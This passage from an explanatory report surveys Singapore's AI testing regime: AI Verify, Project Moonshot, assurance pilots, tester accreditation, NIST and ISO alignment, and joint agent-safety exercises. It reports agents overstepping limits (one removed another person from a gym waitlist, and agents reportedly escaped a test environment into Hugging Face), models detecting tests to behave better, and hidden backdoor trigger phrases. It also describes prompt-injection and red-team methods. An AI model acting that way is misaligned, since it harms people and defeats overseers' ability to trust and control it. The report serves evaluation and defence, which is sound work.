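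The reply is a better answer to the charge of censorship than to the charge of partiality. Readers can usually still see the original post, but the minister whose policy the post criticises may decide what the correction says.

The 2025 law has more safeguards. The Commissioner can act only after a report by or on behalf of a victim, and an appeal committee can change or replace his decision. For most false or defamatory statements, he can order only the publication of the victim's reply, not the removal of the statement. However, the Commissioner must follow the minister's directions and cannot give orders to public agencies. Some members of parliament still worried about overreach when they debated the Bill.

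These arguments matter if Singapore wants to judge other countries' AI systems. The government's reply contains the useful idea of publishing a correction beside the claim so that readers can compare them. A testing body could likewise publish its results and methods alongside the developer's objections.

The criticism raises the harder problem of independence. IMDA, the lead agency for Singapore's AI Safety Institute, must have a website blocked under POFMA when a minister directs it to. The Act's definition of the public interest includes friendly relations with other countries, so a minister could in principle order a correction from a researcher in Singapore who published a test result about a foreign model, if the minister considered the result false.

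A government that disliked a finding about its own country's model would have little reason to accept an appeal that went first to a Singaporean minister. Singapore would need to bar ministers by law from directing its testers, and let the developer appeal to an international panel that could re-examine the whole finding.

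## How does AI Verify test a system, and what does a result show?

AI Verify combines a checklist with software tests, and a company usually runs both on its own AI system. The resulting report contains the company's answers, charts and test scores, but no overall grade. The company and any customer or business partner who reads the report each have to decide whether the results are good enough.

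In May 2022, IMDA said the first version of the toolkit would check what developers claimed about their systems and would not set ethical standards, according to ZDNET. It also stressed that the toolkit could not guarantee a system was free from bias or security risks. The toolkit worked only with some common types of predictive model, such as binary classification and regression. A binary classification model predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether or not a borrower will repay a loan. A regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a flat.

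### What the company supplies

Suppose a bank wants to test a model that decides on loan applications. It first chooses the charts and summaries it wants in the report, or picks a ready-made template, and the software determines which tests and checklists the report requires. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the bank then supplies the trained model as a file, along with the data for each test. The software treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and studying the predictions without examining the code.

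A fairness test needs data showing which group each applicant belongs to and whether they repaid. The bank has this data for the people it lent to but not for those it refused, some of whom would have repaid. If its past decisions were unfair to a group, the test data may leave out the people it wrongly refused.

### The checklist

The checklist covers 11 principles. The current version, in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, divides them into 106 checks. IMDA has mapped this version to American and international standards.

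| Principle | What the company should be able to show | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | It tells the people affected about the AI system | 15 |
| Explainability | It can work out which factors led to a decision | 1 |
| Reproducibility | The system gives consistent results that others can repeat | 10 |
| Safety | It has assessed and reduced the risk of harm | 17 |
| Security | It protects the system and its data from unauthorised access | 14 |
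| Robustness | The system copes with unexpected or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally | 6 |
| Data governance | It manages the quality and origin of its data | 4 |
| Accountability | Particular people answer for the system | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | People can step in at the right points | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | 6 |

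Each check links a desired outcome to a process and to evidence of that process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that people receive accessible information about the system's purpose, limits and risks. The company helps achieve this by writing an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. The company marks the check "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

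This can show that a bank has a policy, but not that any applicant read or understood what the bank told them. The bank also assesses its own answers, unless it hires an external auditor to review them.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is an example of a finished report. It covers a mock credit-risk model from the fictional ABC Company and uses an older checklist with 85 checks. The company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. It still received a complete report, even though it met only about half of the 61 checks that applied and, for some principles, gave no reason for the gaps.

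IMDA updated the checklist in May 2025 to cover generative AI. It now has 17 safety checks, up from 9 in the sample, and 6 fairness checks, down from 10. The number of checks is a poor guide to importance, since explainability has only one but also has a technical test.

### The technical tests

The standard report includes technical tests for only three of the 11 principles: explainability, robustness and fairness. For the other eight, including safety and security, it relies entirely on the checklist.

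The explainability test estimates how much each piece of information influenced the model's predictions. In the sample report, the size of the loan mattered most, followed by income, age, gender and race. The Foundation suggests that the company could share these factors with its stakeholders, or group them into broader categories if they are sensitive. It does not mention that many people would object to a lender using race at all.

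To test robustness, the software alters the test data in ways that might confuse the model, then compares its accuracy before and after. The sample model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report calls this drop large and suggests improvements such as adding noise to the training data. But 50% was already a very poor score, because tossing a coin would get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

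The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups. The company chooses the groups, such as men and women, and answers a series of questions that lead it to a suitable measure of error.

### Testing a loan model for fairness

Suppose the bank's test data includes 100 creditworthy applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The model wrongly refuses 10 of the first group and 25 of the second. The false-refusal rate is the number of creditworthy people refused divided by the total number of creditworthy people:

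- Group A: 10 / 100 = 10%
- Group B: 25 / 100 = 25%

If the bank has chosen this measure, the report will show a gap of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. With so few applicants, a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 5 to 25 points, so group B is probably worse off, but the bank can't be sure by how much.

The report would give the bank an ideal gap of close to zero but no maximum. In the sample report, the AI Verify Foundation recommends no further action if the company considers a gap negligible and acceptable. Otherwise, it recommends that the company look for bias in its data, review the model's settings or adjust its outputs. One bank could therefore retrain its model because of a 15-point gap while another accepted the same gap, and both would have a genuine AI Verify report.

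The choice of measure also matters. The sample report uses the false discovery rate, which here would be the share of refusals that were mistakes. Suppose the test data also includes people who later defaulted, and the model correctly refuses 80% of them in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 10 | 25 |
| Applicants who defaulted | 100 | 250 |
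| Defaulters refused | 80 | 200 |
| False-refusal rate | 10 / 100 = 10% | 25 / 100 = 25% |
| Share of refusals that were mistakes | 10 / 90 = 11% | 25 / 225 = 11% |

There is no gap by the second measure. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The bank may care most about how often its refusals are mistaken, while a creditworthy person in group B cares about the 25% chance of being refused.

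A gap that is tolerable in film recommendations could be unacceptable in lending, which is a good reason not to set one limit for every company. A regulator could still set a limit for lending alone, and without one the bank judges its own results. AI Verify's main benefit is putting the gap in writing, where an outsider can question it. But the bank has no duty to publish the report and could withhold an embarrassing one.

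### From predictions to chatbots

Once a borrower has repaid or defaulted, the bank knows whether its model was right. Chatbots are harder to score because the same question may have many good answers and many bad ones.

In 2024 the Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing large language models and the applications built on them. It runs benchmarks and automated red teaming, in which software generates the attacks, and produces a report, according to AI Verify Foundation (2024). A company connects Moonshot to its application with a digital key and chooses a risk to test, as AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* sets out. It doesn't need to hand over a model file, which suits the many companies whose products run on someone else's model.

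Moonshot often uses a second AI model to score the answers. For one benchmark of harmful content, the Foundation chose LlamaGuard because it missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. If the scoring model misses a harmful answer, that answer is counted as safe in the application's results.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In the pilot, which began in February 2025, the Foundation and IMDA matched the 17 deployers with the 16 testing firms to learn how specialists test finished products. Each product had to use at least one language model, and an outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just check the company's paperwork (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

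For example, PRISM Eval tested Changi Airport's virtual assistant by trying to draw out six kinds of unsafe content. Guardrails AI simulated large numbers of realistic conversations with it to find invented facts, toxic replies and unnecessary refusals. Refusals matter because a chatbot that declined every question would never say anything harmful but would be useless to passengers.

Other testers designed very different tests. Resaro corrupted 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant, for example by removing values or inserting errors, to see whether the assistant could still handle them. Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property. Softserve used past data from Changi General Hospital to test a tool that summarises medical reports.

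Inaccuracy was the most common concern, a priority for at least 15 of the 17 products. Few deployers had suitable test data ready, so testers often had to create realistic examples. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for unsafe content in public-facing products. Many used language models to grade answers, since people cannot read thousands of them, but found that experts still had to design the criteria and check the results.

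IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The pilot is useful evidence about how to test products, but without the results outsiders cannot use it to judge how safe the 17 products were.

The Foundation and IMDA then made the pilot a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also matches companies with testers. By May 2026 they had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That total starts from February 2025, so it appears to include the pilot's 17, which would leave only about 13 new ones in a year. The new cases included AI agents, which only three products in the pilot had used.

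### The January 2026 Starter Kit

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). It covers five risks.

| Risk | How a company might test for it |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions with known answers, and others outside the application's subject |
| Bias in decision making | Change one detail, such as an applicant's gender, and see whether the decision changes |
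| Undesirable content | Try to obtain hateful, illegal or otherwise forbidden content |
| Data leakage | Try to obtain customer records or other sensitive information |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Send messages meant to override the safeguards, or hide them in documents that the application reads |

The 2025 draft left out bias, even though fairness had been one of the three technical tests in AI Verify from early on.

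A company first decides which risks matter and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application's answers, followed by its parts, such as the filters and the document search. Testing the parts can uncover faults that don't show up in the answers. For example, a customer service chatbot might retrieve the wrong company document but still answer correctly because the answer happened to be in its language model's training data. The same fault may give the next customer a wrong answer. Finally, the company compares the results with its thresholds and decides what to fix.

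This gives companies something closer to a pass than the older AI Verify report does, but IMDA has not set a universal pass mark. It argues that the accuracy an application needs depends on its use, so it lets each organisation set its own threshold. A customer who hears that a chatbot "met its safety threshold" therefore learns very little without also knowing the threshold and the test.

Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing its benchmarks on Singaporean law, general facts and locally undesirable content. It did not recommend a standard benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as a fair decision or sensitive data varies too much between applications.

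### Testing agents

An AI agent can complete a task in an unacceptable way. In one case reported by The Straits Times, a user asked an agent to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent got its user into the class could have counted this as a success.

Under IMDA's Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, released on 14 October 2026, testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it saw, what it decided along the way and whether it stayed within its permissions. The four steps are to identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and drew on work by the Singapore AISI.

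Testing agents can also be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. IMDA advises companies to design tests that resemble real use but limit potential harm, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*, a Chinese-language report on the launch. These aims conflict. An agent with access to a fake payment system can't lose real money, but the fake system may lack the weaknesses the agent would find in the real one.

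### Accrediting the testers

It is hard for a company to find a competent outside tester when nobody has defined what makes a tester competent. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026 to address this, and the Foundation launched it on 14 October, two weeks after its target quarter ended. The programme is open to firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, but not to firms that only sell testing software.

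The Foundation judges a firm's testing skills against guidelines such as the January Starter Kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the Foundation charges no fee and may introduce accredited firms to potential customers.

In The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, described the problem that accreditation might solve. He said many testers may simply run public test questions or generic attacks against a client's product, but a proper test has to fit the product, its data and the threats it faces.

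The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five brands also appear among the pilot's testers. This suggests they have relevant experience, but it also means that the scheme's treatment of firms the Foundation does not already know is untested. A buyer also has to check that a firm's accreditation covers the risks it cares about. Because the company that wants a good result hires the tester, accredited firms may feel the same pressure to please clients that financial auditors do.

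### What a pass cannot show

Even a competent, honest test covers only a sample of what people might do with a product. IMDA suggests 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.5% would have about a one in twenty chance of answering 200 questions without a failure. If it handled 10,000 questions a day, it would give an average of 150 bad answers daily.

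Rare failures need far larger tests. Detecting a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 questions per risk, if each question has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing the failure. IMDA's kit gives roughly 10,000, which looks like a mistake, because the chance of seeing no failures in that many questions is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Even with 92,000 questions, the test questions would have to resemble what customers ask, and they would not cover the different questions a clever attacker would ask.

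A pass also applies only to the version tested. The Foundation warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes. A bank's chatbot could change even if the bank does nothing to it, because the company that supplies the underlying model may update that model. Retesting after every update would help, but only if the bank knows about the update.

Tests are weakest against concealed behaviour. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, and a tester who did not know the phrase would be very unlikely to type it. A sufficiently capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers. With the original AI Verify toolkit, a dishonest company could supply a better model file than the one it uses. Testing the live product makes this substitution harder, but it would not reveal the secret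 phrase.

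## How do Singapore's tests fit American and international standards?

A bank in Singapore could complete the AI Verify checklist, but an American partner might still want evidence under a different framework. Singapore has tried to reduce this duplication by matching AI Verify to foreign frameworks and, more ambitiously, by proposing an international standard for testing generative AI.

### The American framework

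The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, like Singapore's frameworks, and divides AI risk management into four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | What this could mean for a bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of managing risk | A named manager answers for the chatbot |
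| Map | Works out where and how people will use the system, and what could go wrong | Staff notice that customers may ask for investment advice |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | Testers count how often the advice is wrong |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, acts on them and plans for failures | The bank blocks investment questions and prepares a way to switch the chatbot off |

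In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which suggests more than 200 actions under these functions.

### One row of the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. IMDA and NIST completed their first one under a US–Singapore economic partnership, and IMDA (2023) announced it on 13 October 2023. It was the first crosswalk either government had completed with another, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* now also includes tables for Japanese and South Korean guidance.

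The first table is too coarse to save a company much work. NIST (2023) matched only broad categories, so its category on building a culture that considers AI risk is matched to all of AI Verify's sections 7.1 to 7.9, on fairness, and 4.1 to 4.6, on safety. The table also uses an older AI Verify checklist, whose numbering IMDA has since changed.

The second crosswalk, NIST (2025), covers generative AI and is much more detailed. It matches each suggested action to particular AI Verify checks. One row pairs the NIST action GV-1.6-001 with AI Verify's security check 5.5.1. GV-1.6-001 is the first action under subcategory 1.6 of the govern function. Under that subcategory, NIST wants an organisation to have a way to inventory its AI systems, with resources that reflect its risk priorities. Under check 5.5.1, the AI Verify Foundation wants a company to track, secure and keep version records of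 AI assets such as models, data, prompts and logs.

If the bank keeps a register of every version of its chatbot's model, prompts and data, and records who changed what, it can answer "yes" to check 5.5.1 and cite the register as evidence. The crosswalk then shows that the same register is relevant to all three NIST actions under subcategory 1.6. The bank's staff don't have to compare the two frameworks themselves or write a second document about the same assets.

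The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the 2023 table as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. This slightly overstates what even the more detailed 2025 table can do. NIST's subcategory covers all of an organisation's AI systems, whereas a company normally completes AI Verify for one system at a time. The bank could have an excellent register for its chatbot but no list of its other AI systems.

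Some matches are looser still. Sixteen NIST actions are matched to a single AI Verify check, 4.9.1, on tracing where AI-generated content came from. The topic comes up often partly because it was one of four that NIST asked its generative AI working group to focus on. If the bank ticks "yes" for this check, its American partner can't tell which of the sixteen actions the bank has taken.

### Mapping, shared methods and mutual recognition

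MDDI said the 2023 crosswalk had achieved "interoperability" between the two countries' frameworks, a term that could describe any of three quite different arrangements.

A mapping, such as a crosswalk, shows which parts of two frameworks resemble each other. With a shared test method, testers in both countries run a test the same way, so each can repeat the other's tests and compare results. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's certificates, so a manufacturer could, for example, test a phone charger once and sell it in both.

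| Arrangement | What it would let the bank do | Does Singapore have it with the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Reuse its AI Verify paperwork when an American partner asks about NIST's framework | Yes, the crosswalks of 2023 and 2025 |
| Shared test method | Get test results in Singapore that an American tester could repeat and compare | Only in part, through international standards that both countries help to write |
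| Mutual recognition | Show a Singapore certificate instead of taking a second test in the US | Not under AI Verify or NIST's framework, since neither produces a certificate |

The main obstacle to mutual recognition is that Singapore's tests don't produce a certificate. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit has no pass or fail, so an American regulator would have no Singaporean verdict on a chatbot to accept. Singapore's accreditation scheme doesn't provide one either, because it covers testing firms rather than AI systems.

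The crosswalk matches several of NIST's measurement actions to AI Verify check 4.1.1, which lets each company choose its own benchmarks and pass marks. So the crosswalk doesn't create a shared test method either.

### Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China.

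The AI Verify Foundation has mapped its checklist to this standard. Wael William Diab, the American who chairs SC 42, says on the Foundation's website that the mapping shows Singapore's support for global harmonisation, but he is not a neutral judge because the standard is his own committee's. NIST has also mapped its framework to a final draft of the standard. It matches subcategory 1.6 to sections on documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff, so the bank could use its chatbot register a third time.

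An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. Enterprise Singapore (EnterpriseSG), the government's enterprise development agency, leads Singapore's adoption of the standard and its accreditation programme, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). An American customer may find this certificate more useful than an AI Verify report, because the same standard is available in the United States. But a customer choosing to trust the certificate is much less than a government agreeing to accept it.

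The certificate also covers the bank's procedures, not the chatbot's answers, so a well-run bank could hold one even if its chatbot gives made-up interest rates.

### Singapore's proposed testing standard: ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing the systems themselves. It would cover generative AI systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots and summarising tools. IMDA and EnterpriseSG say it builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and would make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

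*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page on which Britain's standards body, BSI, invited comments on the proposal, explains that it responds to inconsistent testing of these systems and to requests for a common approach, including from model developers. The proposed document would explain how to conduct benchmarking and red teaming, how to interpret the results, and what each method can and can't find.

As planned, the standard would leave out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. This is understandable, because the right number depends on the product and the risk, but it weakens the standard's promise of comparable results. One tester could send a chatbot 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both might conform. IMDA's own Starter Kit is more specific and suggests how many questions to ask.

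The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Data poisoning can plant the secret trigger phrases that ordinary tests are unlikely to find. The proposal also focuses on text, but agents can take actions such as paying refunds, so the standard would cover only part of what IMDA's October 2026 kit for agents examines.

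### How ISO votes, and how far the standard has got

Each country has one vote at ISO, cast through its national standards body. Members first vote on whether to start a project. For a full International Standard, experts then write a draft, and once the committee has studied and agreed on it, the member bodies vote. At least 75% of those voting must approve, according to ISO (2026), and a final draft needs the same majority. If 35 countries voted, nine could block the text, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone.

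ISO/IEC 42119-8 has an easier route to approval. ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, a type of document it uses when a subject is still developing, although Singapore's announcement called it an international standard. A Technical Specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee members who vote.

The vote on starting the project had closed by 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN. So when Singapore publicised the proposal in April 2026, members had already agreed to work on it, though not to any particular text. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as an approved work item at the early stage 20.00, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft.

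According to ISO (2025), members voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 42119-2, an earlier part of the same series, from 9 June to 4 August 2025. ISO published the standard, an overview of testing AI systems, that November. Singapore's document could move as quickly once it reaches a ballot, but the working group has to finish the text first.

### Standards as diplomacy

SC 42 held its 17th plenary meeting in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, its first in South-east Asia. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, including delegations from the United States and China. The agenda included the proposed testing standard.

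ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is one of the few settings where American and Chinese experts work on the same AI text and then vote on it under the same rules. The committee usually reaches agreement. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that members passed the resolutions unanimously unless otherwise noted. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the subject matter, since definitions and working groups don't threaten any country's national security.

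Singapore is also less central to this cooperation than its role as host suggests. An American chaired SC 42, ANSI ran its secretariat, a Chinese expert led one of its working groups and two British experts led the joint group responsible for testing (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu, China, in November 2025. American and Chinese experts would meet in these committees whether or not Singapore hosted them. Singapore contributed a proposal on a subject it knows well, which is a good way for a small country to influence a text that larger ones will use.

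Singapore has also used standards work to gain influence in its region. It leads for ASEAN on AI in a regional group on digital trade standards. Officials at the plenary called for emerging economies to take a larger part in writing standards, according to MLex. The week before the plenary, Singapore hosted a regional training workshop, organised with ANSI. The deputy head of the US embassy opened it and a State Department official spoke, according to ANSI's *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026). The United States evidently sees standards as part of foreign policy, and China has little reason to regard such events as neutral.

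The larger limit is that a standard for a testing method does not set a safety threshold. Two countries can agree on how to measure the alcohol in a driver's breath and still set different legal limits, or none. The American and Chinese delegations could likewise both approve ISO/IEC 42119-8 while disagreeing about how often a model may give dangerous answers. Their approval would not oblige either country to test its models, let foreigners examine them or publish the results.

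A common method would still be useful if the two governments later agreed on a limit, because they would not also have to argue about how to measure it. Standards can also acquire legal force when a regulator or a contract refers to them. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members are generally expected to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a voluntary ISO document carries more weight abroad than Singapore's own frameworks.

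SC 42 has only begun to lay the groundwork for certifying AI products. In April 2026 it opened a ballot on whether to develop a framework for describing AI systems as objects of conformity assessment, the formal process of checking whether something meets stated requirements (ISO, 2026). Inspectors would need such a description to agree on what they were certifying, which could be a model, a chatbot built on it, or one version of either.

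Singapore's proposal is also aimed mainly at the ordinary problems of companies that use generative AI. BSI lists the risks as invented facts, toxic content, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. The proposal also includes red teaming for potential misuse, but it would not give governments a method for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

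## Can Singapore's AI Safety Institute test for dangerous capabilities?

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI) cannot yet test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities on its own. It has led a large international test of how safely AI agents behave in nine languages, but that test mostly measured whether agents refuse or mishandle risky tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much harm a model could do without safeguards. This requires early access to the model, specialists in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and much more money than the institute appears to have.

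### Origins, mandate and money

The Digital Trust Centre, which houses the Singapore AI Safety Institute, opened at Nanyang Technological University on 1 November 2022. Professor Lam Kwok Yan directs the centre. When it took on the AI safety role in May 2024, it listed testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, content assurance, and governance as its initial interests. The institute is supposed to fill gaps in the science of AI safety and give the government scientific advice. Its mandate is research, and no Singapore law requires developers to hand over models for testing.

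The centre's $50 million grant was for five years from October 2022, so it will run out around September 2027 unless the government renews it. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Centre for Future Generations, lists US$37 million in set-up funding for Singapore, which appears to be the same grant in American dollars. Spread evenly, the grant comes to about US$7 million a year, and it also has to pay for other research and for training 100 specialists in digital trust.

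The UK AI Security Institute, the best-known body of this kind, had about £50 million a year, while most national institutes had around US$10 million, according to veda.ng, a personal website that credits the figures to October 2024 work by a Washington think tank. The website also reports that the UK institute now lists more than 100 technical staff. Singapore's institute gives no headcount in its public description. These figures are second-hand and some are old, but by them the UK institute has roughly nine times as much money, and there would still be a gap after a large correction.

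In October 2026, Teo said the institute was working with foreign partners and third-party testers to build Singapore's technical capabilities to evaluate advanced AI systems, CNA reported. She did not claim that it already had them.

### The international network

The institute does much of its testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes and similar government offices. The network grew out of an agreement in Seoul in May 2024. Its original members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

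Before the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warned that cooperation would require staff time, capacity and possibly money from its members, and that they needed clear goals. Joint tests are a sensible response because each one has a defined question and produces methods that every member can use.

The network held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they showed "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". In the second, the institutes tested how models handled conversations in several languages, and one AI model judged the answers. In the best results, about 99% of answers were safe. Models did worst on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

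### Fraud and leaked data in nine languages

The third exercise moved from testing conversations to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. All the original members took part except the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. Both mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they focused less on the models' scores than on what went wrong during testing.

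Singapore's strand began with 156 tasks. The team took tasks from seven public tests. Few public tests for agents existed, so it rewrote some tasks made for chatbots, turning questions about how to do something into orders to do it. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. The team also wrote 132 simulated tools, so an agent could appear to send money or submit a form without affecting anyone.

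The institutes then translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Code was the hardest part to translate. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety. Some tasks also needed cultural changes. For example, the Hindi version of a Kenyan task replaced the mobile payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one.

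Singapore's institute ran every task on Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, using two models as agents. The report does not name them, but Model A was larger and closed, and Model B was smaller and open. Human graders and two other AI models then judged the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and every tool it used. The exercise produced 2,808 records across nine languages and the two agents.

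| Type of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses outright |
| Harmless request with a hidden attack | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to someone else | The hidden instruction does not work, and the agent does not refuse the harmless request |
| Harmless request that is vague or carries a hidden risk | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | The agent finishes without doing harm, or asks for clarification |

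Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed about 23%, with rates from about 14% to 35%. Both did far worse than the models in the earlier conversational exercise, but the two exercises also used different models and topics.

Model A did not necessarily do something harmful in the other 54% of tasks, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, and that testers should report each type of task separately.

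A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders who examined the Farsi results found many more failed tool calls, and the agent often started a harmful task in both languages but finished it only in English. The graders expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become better at it. This is the most useful finding for assessing dangerous capabilities, because a good safety score today may not predict how safe the next model will be.

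The sample was also small. A score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so most comparisons between two languages are weak. Across the two models, the pass rate was about 40% on English tasks and 37% on Hindi tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Each figure also comes from a single run. South Korea's institute partly addressed this by running Model A five times at each of eleven settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. It found no significant differences, but the AI judges did the scoring.

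### How reliable were the AI judges?

Model C, the better judge, disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D disagreed in 23% to 41%. UK AISI reported averages of about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D.

The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human graders recognised a crime, but the AI judges classed the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The human graders counted that as a failure because the agent had already started to comply, while some AI judges counted it as a pass.

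Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent human grading. Graders differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some chose "not applicable" where others gave a verdict. Still, the AI judges generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the developer of Model D claims support only for English. A laboratory that trusted an AI judge in those languages could misgrade a quarter or more of its results without knowing which ones.

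Some agents also noticed that the exercise was not real. One agent, asked to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and added advice about using such simulations responsibly. The graders found at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B in English alone.

### The cyber tests

The UK's strand came closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation because it measured what agents could do. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. Seah and colleagues do not list Singapore in either group. So Singapore's institute got no direct practice from the one part of the exercise that measured a dangerous capability.

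The testers gave two openly available models two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. InterCode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 at a professional level. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Testing one model on both sets could use almost three billion tokens.

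In one round, the stronger model, Model E, solved about 68% of the InterCode attempts and 11% of the Cybench attempts. Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because Model E mostly used the extra tokens to repeat plans that had already failed. When the testers removed one of the tools, the agents usually worked around the loss, for example by running the missing commands from inside another program.

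The repeated attempts also give a reason to be cautious about Singapore's single runs. Model E solved 39 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. A single run would have shown each of those puzzles as either solved or unsolved. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per task might have been enough for these models.

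The cyber strand also had faults. In 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, the records showed signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a broken connection. One puzzle gave the agents the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. The report's detailed results show that Model E got worse at higher temperatures while Model F hardly changed, but its recommendations swap the two models, and the UK institute's online summary repeats the mistake. A newcomer should expect to make similar errors, since specialists at a well-funded institute made these.

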